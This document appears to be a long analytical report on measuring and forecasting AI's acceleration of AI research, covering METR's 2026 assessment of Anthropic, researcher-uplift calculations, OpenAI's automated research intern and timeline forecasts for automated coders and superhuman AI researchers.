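A more convincing test would ask experts and models to predict which of two untried ideas would work better, then run both. Nobody would have to judge the quality of the reasoning, and neither side could benefit from questions chosen because the other had got them wrong. Large experiments would be expensive, but researchers could begin with ideas that take a few hours to test.

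The existing evidence suggests that AI's research taste is improving, but not that it is catching up with performance on checkable research. Performance on Anthropic's training-code task rose more than 17-fold in 11 months. Open-ended research has no comparable series of results, since ResearchGym and the Kirgis experiment used different questions, budgets and scoring methods. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, which would help show whether the agents' judgement is improving.

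### Replacing taste with more experiments

An AI with poor taste could still do good research if it could test enough ideas. Suppose that 2% of one researcher's ideas work and 10% of another's do. If the ideas are independent, the first researcher needs 50 experiments on average to find one that works, and the second needs ten. The cost of the first researcher's worse taste depends on the price of an experiment:

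| Cost of each experiment | At a 2% success rate | At a 10% success rate | Extra cost of worse taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $500 | $100 | $400 |
| $10,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| $1 million | $50 million | $10 million | $40 million |

These invented numbers illustrate why the automated alignment researchers did so well. They could make many similar attempts and keep the best one. They tried about 150 methods for each failure, which at 30 minutes each needed only about 75 hours of training on one chip. Their scores kept rising during the search, even though the variety of their ideas stayed flat or declined slightly.

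More attempts help only if the agent can tell which is best. In ResearchGym, where a program supplied the score, agents stopped improving after about nine hours and spent much of the remaining time repeating similar experiments. In the Kirgis experiment, the agents could have run more experiments but did not know which ones would rescue their papers. Greenblatt's remedy, being more thorough, also becomes expensive when each experiment uses a lot of compute. He argues that AI would need research taste at least as good as the best experts' to get more out of expensive experiments than they do.

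A company can reduce this problem by testing ideas on small models first. The value of those tests depends on whether the results hold at larger scale, and the evidence is mixed. The methods from the August alignment experiment still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, while the method from April did not carry over cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models. Chen and colleagues ran agents for a week on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, and the agents reduced all ten failures together, so search can also work on models larger than the very smallest.

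Greenblatt thinks training could also improve agents' use of expensive resources. Companies can't run RL with thousands of full-scale experiments, but they could train agents on smaller ones and hope that the agents learn to choose full-scale experiments carefully too. He suspects this transfer might not be very hard. How much taste agents need also depends on whether he is right that much of the field's progress is unimaginative. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving a score that someone has already chosen.

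## Measurements inside the AI companies

AI companies use their newest models in their own research months before outsiders can, so automation should appear first in their internal records. Those records could also show whether faster coding speeds up a whole research programme, which tests on single projects can't. In 2026, Anthropic gave METR what METR called unprecedented access to its records. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

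### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews and studied training compute, headcount, code output, staff surveys and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not try the unreleased models itself, so it depended on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

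Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

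That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only how precisely the index measures each model, and not the choices METR made in fitting the trend. The estimate changes a good deal when METR makes other choices:

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| Other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |
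| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's own estimate in its safety report on Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |

Most of the alternatives in the second row fit the data about equally well, so there is no strong statistical reason to prefer 1.9 to a much smaller number. METR offers two possible explanations for the 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, which would make the rise since then look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR's overall judgement of about twofold also draws on evidence it could not publish.

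### A single jump or a faster trend

One big improvement can make growth look faster for a while even if the underlying pace has not changed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, acknowledges that someone looking only at the released models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.) A much larger pretraining run, of the kind Greenblatt had expected in 2026, could have caused such a jump.

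METR's data count against this explanation. The analysis included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Their scores suggested that a lasting change of pace was more likely than a single jump. METR also saw how much compute Anthropic used for different kinds of training and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

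Bigger training runs contributed to Anthropic's progress both before and after October 2025. METR claims that the runs did not start growing faster, so the extra progress must have come from something else. For example, Anthropic might have found better training methods or built better RL environments, with or without much help from AI.

### What the index can show about judgement

The benchmarks in the index consist mostly of tasks that are easy to check, which METR lists as a reason it might be overestimating the acceleration. But METR has also seen signs that the index sometimes rises more slowly than a model's effect on real work. It says it is less sure how the acceleration carries over to broader, less well-specified tasks.

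A doubled growth rate therefore does not show that models' research taste is improving twice as fast. Anthropic's researchers still have to decide which training methods to test and which large runs to pay for, and these decisions are hard to check. But if their research as a whole now produces gains twice as fast, then poor AI judgement has not stopped AI from speeding up that research, at least while people supply the missing judgement.

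Anthropic staff told METR that, as of October, AI sped up research mainly by assisting them. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. However, researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon do so.

According to one researcher, people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they could try far more. This helps explain how AI assistance could matter so much, since researchers can run more experiments instead of relying on taste to choose which ideas to try, as long as the company has enough compute.

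### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but calls the estimate subjective and very uncertain. If progress had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for the estimate from the published version.

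Hiring is another possible cause of the speed-up, and one researcher told METR it was probably the biggest. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It also thinks Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, in which case some of the later increase would be a return to an ordinary pace.

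METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months. It considered limits on data, compute for training and experiments, and how far researchers can improve their algorithms. But its view changed several times as it received more detail, and it said it was not confident in the conclusion. A shortage of good research ideas would probably slow improvement in algorithms, so METR's finding is mild evidence that Anthropic was not about to run out of ideas.

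### The evidence Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. Even the full report might not have settled the matter, because METR found that much of the withheld evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

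Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

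Both organisations had interests at stake. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news of faster progress. But its chief executive had recently called for the industry to slow down, which made the same news awkward. METR disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

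Anthropic's earlier statements were more cautious than its private analysis. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just below two, and it considered a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

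The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it as a warning threshold. As Cotra describes the company's policy, overall progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation must be a plausible cause. In a filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

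### How much faster staff say they work

In informal polls on Slack in October, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff answered them with little thought and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

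METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for similar reasons. Anthropic had used the survey in a risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but thought the survey provided little evidence of this.

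People can work much faster without producing much more of value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. These numbers may be too high, since developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April, suggests a strict definition of a multiple such as "four times as productive". AI provides a fourfold uplift if the company would be indifferent between its present situation and having no AI but technical staff who work at four times normal speed in everything they do, including meetings and thinking. The post called it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were this useful. The calculations below use this strict definition of researcher uplift.

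### Cotra's estimate of a tenfold uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

**From overall progress to better algorithms.** A model improves when the company uses more compute to train it, and when researchers find algorithms that get more out of the same compute. METR found no acceleration in the growth of training compute, so all of the extra progress must come from algorithms. If c is the share of earlier progress that came from more compute, and overall progress is now M times as fast, algorithms must be improving faster by a factor of

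- (M − c) / (1 − c)

When M is 2, this gives 2.5 if compute supplied a third of the earlier progress, and 3 if it supplied half. Cotra also estimates about 2.5 to 3, but she widens the range to between 2 and 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the acceleration is or how much of it is due to AI.

**From better algorithms to faster researchers.** Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so speeding up their work does not speed up discoveries by the same factor. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, and uses a standard economic formula known as Cobb–Douglas:

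- pace of discovery = √(labour × experiment compute)

If AI raises only the labour term, that term has to grow fourfold to double the pace of discovery and ninefold to triple it.

**Allowing for harder discoveries.** When research speeds up, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, and each further improvement takes more work. Before the acceleration, Anthropic offset this by hiring people and buying compute at a fairly steady rate. At twice the pace, AI has to supply the additional work, so the uplift needed to sustain that pace rises over time. Cotra suggests it might be about tenfold after several months of faster progress.

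She stresses that the answer is very uncertain, though she notes that it lines up with the 12-fold figure from the staff polls. Applying her first two steps to the other growth rates METR considered possible shows how sensitive it is:

| Overall progress, compared with before | How much faster algorithms must improve | Researcher uplift required, before allowing for harder discoveries |
|---|---|---|
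| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, the calculation implies only the sort of uplift that many people already report. It implies a tenfold uplift only if progress has about doubled and AI caused nearly all of the increase. The result also depends on the formula. If labour counted for 70% of the pace of discovery and experiment compute for 30%, doubled progress would require only a 3.7- to 4.8-fold uplift before the third step.

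### The limit set by work that is not sped up

A tenfold uplift is difficult to reconcile with the evidence that AI helps much less with judgement than with code. Suppose that AI speeds up 70% of a researcher's work and has no effect on the other 30%. Even if the first part took no time at all, the researcher would still need 30% of the original time, so the uplift could not exceed 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. More generally, if u is the share of the work that AI doesn't speed up, and AI makes the rest s times as fast, the uplift is

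- 1 / (u + (1 − u) / s)

| Share of work not sped up | Uplift if the rest is 10 times as fast | Uplift if the rest is 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

A tenfold uplift is therefore possible only if less than 10% of researchers' work is unaffected by AI. Waiting for an experiment to run may not count towards this share, since Cotra treats experiment compute separately. But discussing results, planning large training runs and working out why a method failed all count as labour. In April, Anthropic said AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement.

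The limit assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. They might spend less time choosing between two experiments if AI makes it easy to set up both. A task that took 30% of their time could then take less, even if AI never got better at it. This works well for cheap experiments, but researchers would still have to choose between expensive ones.

If too much of the work is hard to speed up or replace, one of the inputs to Cotra's calculation must be wrong. The index may overstate the acceleration, or hiring and other causes may explain more of it than METR guessed. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing records of how its researchers have spent their time since 2024.

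### Kwa's estimate from code output

In a personal note that some of his colleagues disagree with, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to calculate, without benchmark scores, how much AI increases researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa asked what this increase implies if researchers divide their time sensibly between coding and other work.

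His simplest model is another Cobb–Douglas formula. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't speed up the rest of their work. Their output is then multiplied by the square root of the increase in code, so eight times as much code means about 2.8 times as much output.

One might expect this to depend heavily on whether additional code can make up for a shortage of other work. Surprisingly, it hardly does. If code is a poor substitute, researchers who can code faster will spend less time on it and more on whatever is holding them back. The company could then see an eightfold increase in code only if coding had become extremely fast. If code is a good substitute, they will spend more of their time coding, and a smaller gain in speed is enough. Kwa's formulas give these results for three values of the elasticity of substitution, where a higher value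 means that code substitutes better for other work:

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in coding speed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

Kwa thinks that coding has sped up by a factor of less than 23 and that Anthropic's staff spend more than 17% of their time on it, so he considers an elasticity below 0.5 unlikely. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of only 0.25 for software production on GitHub. In Kwa's model, that would mean researchers were coding about 270 times as fast and spending less than 2% of their time on it. Both estimates could be right, because stages of software production may not behave like the tasks in one researcher's day. Anthropic's staff may also be writing a lot of code that does little for research, in which case Kwa's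 method would overestimate the uplift.

He takes that possibility seriously and describes several ways the true figure could be below two:

- **Longer code.** In METR's first developer trial, people who were allowed to use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task. With the central estimate of 1.83, Anthropic's eightfold increase would be equivalent to only 4.4 times as much code, and the simple formula would give an uplift of 2.1.
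- **Code of little value.** AI makes it cheap to build things that nobody would have written by hand. Kwa borrows Tom Cunningham's term "Cadillac tasks" for this kind of work.
- **Poor use of time.** Researchers may code more because it has become more enjoyable or because the company expects it, even if other work would be more useful.

Kwa has a good reply to the objection about longer code. Output per person was already 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 times the next quarter. The newer models do not seem much wordier than the older ones, so most of that rise must have another cause. He has less to say against the other two objections. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's developer trials, told him that if AI used 1.5 times as many lines and about half of the code had very little value, the real increase would be closer to 2.5 times,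 the square root of which is only 1.6.

After considering these objections, Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. The total could be higher, since he assumes that AI does not help with anything else, but his estimate is still far below Cotra's estimate of ten. Kwa cites a formula from Greenblatt that gives labour slightly more weight than compute. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.8 makes research 1.8 times as fast. If growth in compute accounted for between a third and a half of earlier progress, the same uplift would make overall progress only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

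That is within the range METR considers possible, and close to its estimate when all developers' models are included. Timing may explain part of the difference from Cotra, since Kwa's data end in June, while METR's assessment includes models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Researchers also do many things besides coding, and AI may have begun to help with more of them.

### How much research Claude leads

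Researcher uplift does not distinguish an AI that helps people from one that could replace them. Anthropic tried to measure that difference directly in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, which estimated how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude models made the ratings, so these shares would be too high if the models overrate their own contribution.

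If the 26% is a share of the work that people would otherwise have done, the formula for unaffected work gives a rough estimate of its contribution. If Claude's work required no supervision and AI helped with nothing else, people would have 74% of the work left, for an uplift of 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. Most of the uplift that Kwa and Cotra infer must therefore come from AI helping people with work they still lead, as Anthropic staff also told METR.

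The rise from 1% to 26% took six months. Benjamin Todd, quoted in thezvi, calculates that if the trend continues, Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. But companies usually first automate the work that is easiest to hand over. If the remaining 74% contains most of the hard-to-check decisions, the share could level off well below 100%. Ratings broken down by type of work would show whether Claude has begun to lead in choosing experiments as well as running them.

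### OpenAI's research intern and risk rating

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities.

Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the intern's successes on tasks of four to eight hours. An intern that needs help can still be useful, but these successes are weak evidence of what it could do without human researchers. The announcement also gives no completion rate for tasks of several days, which is the length in OpenAI's definition.

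Ramez Naam argued in September that OpenAI's results on real research tasks had been flat, even as benchmark scores rose. If he is right, models are improving on benchmarks without getting much better at the work researchers actually give them, which makes METR's doubts about applying the index to less well-specified tasks more important. His argument is compatible with METR's assessment because METR measured how fast Anthropic's research was improving its models, while Naam looked at how well OpenAI's models did individual tasks. A company could speed up research by using AI for the many small tasks it already does well, even if the models made no progress on harder ones.

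On 17 November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its risk thresholds, defined this level in April 2025. A model qualifies if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. The tests behind the rating are all checkable and resemble the work of a research engineer.

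The threshold therefore concerns how much a model helps researchers. Giving every researcher an assistant would double the number of people working, but it would not make each researcher think or decide ten times as fast. A model could also meet the definition while the person it assists still chooses every research direction.

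## Forecasts from trends and simulation models

To turn measurements like these into a date, a forecaster chooses a quantity that has been growing, decides what value an automated engineer or researcher would need to reach, and estimates when the trend will get to that value. Most quantities with a long record come from tasks that are easy to check, so the forecaster also has to guess how far AI lags on hard-to-check work and whether that lag will stay the same.

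### Extrapolating the time horizon

Take 3.1 hours in April 2026 as the best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks, and suppose that an AI needs a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) to replace a company's programmers. The number of doublings required is

- log₂(2,000 / 3.1) ≈ 9.3

This takes about 37 months, until mid-2029, if the horizon doubles every four months, and about 65 months, until late 2031, if it doubles every seven. Starting from the four hours that Naam gives for Claude Mythos Preview would make these dates only one to three months earlier.

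Since an engineer's job includes work that is harder to check than METR's tasks, a one-year horizon on those tasks might not be enough. The forecaster can allow for this by requiring a longer one:

| Horizon required on METR's tasks | Doublings | Date if each takes 4 months | Date if each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.3 | May 2029 | September 2031 |
| 2 years | 10.3 | September 2029 | April 2032 |
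| 3 years | 10.9 | December 2029 | August 2032 |
| 10 years | 12.7 | July 2030 | September 2033 |
| 33 years | 14.4 | January 2031 | September 2034 |

Doubling or tripling the requirement delays the forecast date by less than a year. If AI's horizon doubles every four months, AI would meet even a requirement 25 times as long before the end of 2030. If it doubles every seven months, the horizon would be only about five months by then, too short for even the one-year requirement.

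The 10-year row comes from an April 2025 forecast by Lifland, who guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months on real work but ten years on METR's tasks, according to Lifland and Jurkovic. Part of this 20-fold difference accounts for the people METR times being slower than an AI company's experts. Jurkovic required a horizon of only a month and a half. The 33-year row applies the gap Naam calculated between METR-style horizons and OpenAI's internal tasks.

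All these dates assume the gap stays the same size. If horizons grow more slowly on hard-to-check work, the delay is much longer. Greenblatt thinks taste improves two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole, which would lengthen a four-month doubling time to 8 to 12 months. Even starting from the same 3.1 hours, AI would then reach a one-year horizon between mid-2032 and mid-2035.

Some forecasters expect each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the last, because an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic modelled this by making each doubling 10% shorter. If the first takes four months, AI reaches a one-year horizon after 25 months, in May 2028, and an infinite horizon after 40 months. Tripling the required horizon to allow for hard-to-check work then delays the date by only about two months, although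 the evidence for this curve comes from tasks that are easy to check.

### How the AI Futures Model works

A simple extrapolation leaves out changes in computing power and the help AI gives its own developers. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a simulation that includes both. The simulation runs many times with different values for uncertain quantities, and each run produces a date.

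The simulation measures progress in effective compute, which is the compute used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company uses four times as much compute and its algorithms need a third as much for the same result, effective compute has grown 12-fold.

The next step is to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. At first, the forecasters estimated this by extending METR's time horizon and choosing the horizon an Automated Coder would require. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that Kokotajlo initially chose an 80% horizon of three years, then cut it to one year in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Nobody knows the right number, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other ways of setting the requirement, based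 on uplift and revenue.

They prefer uplift. If AI makes programmers u times as fast, the quantity they extend is u − 1, which is zero when AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that u − 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold uplift:

- log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028

If uplift were only 1.2, the upper end of the range Kokotajlo took from METR's second trial, the same growth would take until May 2029. Starting from an uplift of 2 but doubling every ten months would give a date in early 2030.

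Uplift can capture hard-to-check work, because an engineer who spends half the day reviewing bad designs is not working 20 times as fast. By the formula for work that AI does not speed up, a 20-fold uplift is impossible if more than 5% of coding work remains at its old pace. But the trend so far may come mostly from speeding up the easier 95%. Halstead similarly reasoned that poor judgement about what is true or what the user wants should already be holding uplift down, but could slow the trend further once it becomes the main constraint.

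Revenue also partly reflects hard-to-check work, because customers pay for what they find useful. Revenue at the leading companies has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. However, a company could earn a lot from simple tasks, and no one knows what revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder.

After full coding automation, the simulation focuses on research taste. It places an AI on a scale of human researchers, and AIs higher on the scale make more progress from each experiment. In Lifland's original estimate, a top researcher got 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as a median one. If the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, and each standard deviation raises value by the same factor, that factor is about 1.55. How fast AI moves up this scale largely determines how soon a Superhuman AI Researcher follows the Automated Coder.

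#### Feedback from automation

Each improvement in AI also speeds up the research that produces the next one. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a compact version of this loop:

- growth in software efficiency = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here L is human labour, f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, C is compute and S is the current efficiency of the software. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute matter. β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

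Dividing L by 1 − f represents people moving to the tasks that remain. When AI has automated half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much labour, and when it has automated 90%, each gets ten times as much. If α is 0.5, an illustrative value, that tenfold increase makes research about 3.2 times as fast. Faster research raises effective compute, which raises f and speeds up research further.

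The share of tasks automated, f, follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Hard-to-check tasks are therefore automated last, but enough effective compute eventually automates nearly all of them. A sceptic who thinks these tasks need a new paradigm would add a group of tasks that effective compute alone does not automate.

The AI Futures Model similarly assumes that progress in training data is proportional to progress in algorithms, so it does not separately represent a company running out of good ways to score judgement. Lifland thought that modelling data separately would probably make his forecast a little later, especially where synthetic data is unreliable. Kokotajlo was less worried and found it quite plausible that current kinds of systems could automate almost all AI research if trained in far more varied and longer environments.

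### Forecasts from April 2025 to August 2026

The forecast behind *AI 2027* allowed separate time for hard-to-check work. One of its two methods began with an AI that had mastered a set of research-engineering tasks with objective scores, then added up the time needed to close each remaining gap. To close the "feedback loops" gap, the AI had to work without supplied tests, from only a vague description of the project. Lifland's median estimate for this gap was 6 months, Jurkovic's was 3, and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave 18, all at the 2024 rate of progress. These estimates were based on how much AI scores fell when the scaffold could no longer keep the best of several attempts. That drop approximates the effect of losing a verifier, although the tasks themselves still had one.

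Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, later clarified that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The team's dates have since moved in both directions:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Other medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | | 2030 | Jurkovic 2028, FutureSearch 2033 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2030 | Mid-2032 | |
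| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Halstead January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | The other authors also chose 2027 |

The December 2025 forecast was later mainly because the simulation changed. With Lifland's median settings, the new version projected a superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than a comparable version of the old one. About two years of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. This assumption changed partly because the old version had ignored the growing difficulty of new discoveries and miscalculated intermediate speed-ups. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, and modelling the compute needed for experiments added another. The rest came from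 revised estimates, mostly of time horizons.

The forecasts then moved earlier as horizons kept growing quickly. By August, Kokotajlo's three ways of setting the requirement gave almost the same date, which made him more confident. The three methods are not fully independent, because the same person chose the inputs for all of them. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen those of the simple uplift calculation before he set his uplift inputs.

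The ranges were still wide in August. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030. Halstead thought the simulation's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

Another check compares the *AI 2027* scenario with what has happened since. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction, while uplift had reached only 17% of its predicted value by the forecasters' own estimate. The reply was that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Even so, uplift was far behind the scenario, and it is the measure that best reflects AI's usefulness to researchers.

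### The November update

METR's assessment of Anthropic reversed that result. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used it to calculate that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. That acceleration came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their simulation, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

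On 10 November, all the authors forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. They based this on several simple extrapolations and a revised use of their simulation:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher | Treatment of hard-to-check skill |
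|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line and convert it to research taste | July or September 2027 | Assumes that taste keeps pace with measured progress |
| Extend the uplift staff report | Mid-2028 | Includes judgement if staff estimate their speed correctly |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's research at different levels of automation | Late 2027 | Includes judgement, but assumes it follows the same trend as easier work |
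| Extend the growth in uplift gained from each index point | July or December 2027 | Assumes that the link between benchmarks and useful research keeps strengthening |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 | Assumes that AI can keep speeding up software research without more chips |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 | Assumes that taste rises with effective compute |

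Several methods start from the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The straight-line extrapolation and the filtered simulation both depend on the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and the extrapolation is a simplified version of the simulation. The forecast based on reported uplift depends least on benchmarks and gives the latest date, although staff may overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

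The filtered simulation needs the most caution. The forecasters kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In the median surviving run, AI already matched the research taste of a median researcher by September, though nobody observed this ability directly. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the forecast dates became later.

Filtering gives the right answer if the acceleration really was 1.7-fold and the simulation is sound. But METR could have overestimated it. Suppose a forecaster had given a 4% chance to an acceleration this large, and that an assessment like METR's would report one 90% of the time when it was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't. After such a report, the chance that it is real is

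- (0.04 × 0.9) / (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 27%

The error rates in this calculation are invented, and a forecaster with other evidence of acceleration would start well above 4%. The calculation only shows why someone who trusted the August simulation should not switch entirely to the runs that match the new figure. If the new figure makes a forecaster distrust the simulation, there is little reason to trust its most extreme runs. Lifland and colleagues also investigated why their simulation had been wrong, but reached no strong conclusion.

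### Whether research taste rises steadily

If research taste keeps rising as the forecasters assume, most of the remaining disagreement is over a few years' difference in timing. If it levels off below that of the best human researchers, AI could become an Automated Coder without being able to replace the research staff. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* criticizes trend extrapolations for relying on what is easy to measure instead of on how close AI is to doing AI research.

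The AI Futures Model bases its rate of improvement in research taste on how quickly AI has passed through the human range on various other measures. This is reasonable if taste resembles those skills. But the best records are for skills that are easy to score, so the data may leave out the kind of skill that improves slowly.

The result depends on both where AI starts and how fast it rises. In this example, a Superhuman AI Researcher is three standard deviations above the median researcher, and the rates are illustrative:

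| AI's taste in September 2026 | Rising 3 standard deviations a year | Rising 1 a year | Rising 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to a median researcher's | September 2027 | September 2029 | September 2032 |
| 3 standard deviations below | September 2028 | September 2032 | September 2038 |

AI could therefore miss the November forecast by two years and still reach the milestone by the end of 2030. It would need to already have the taste of a median researcher, or improve much faster than one standard deviation a year.

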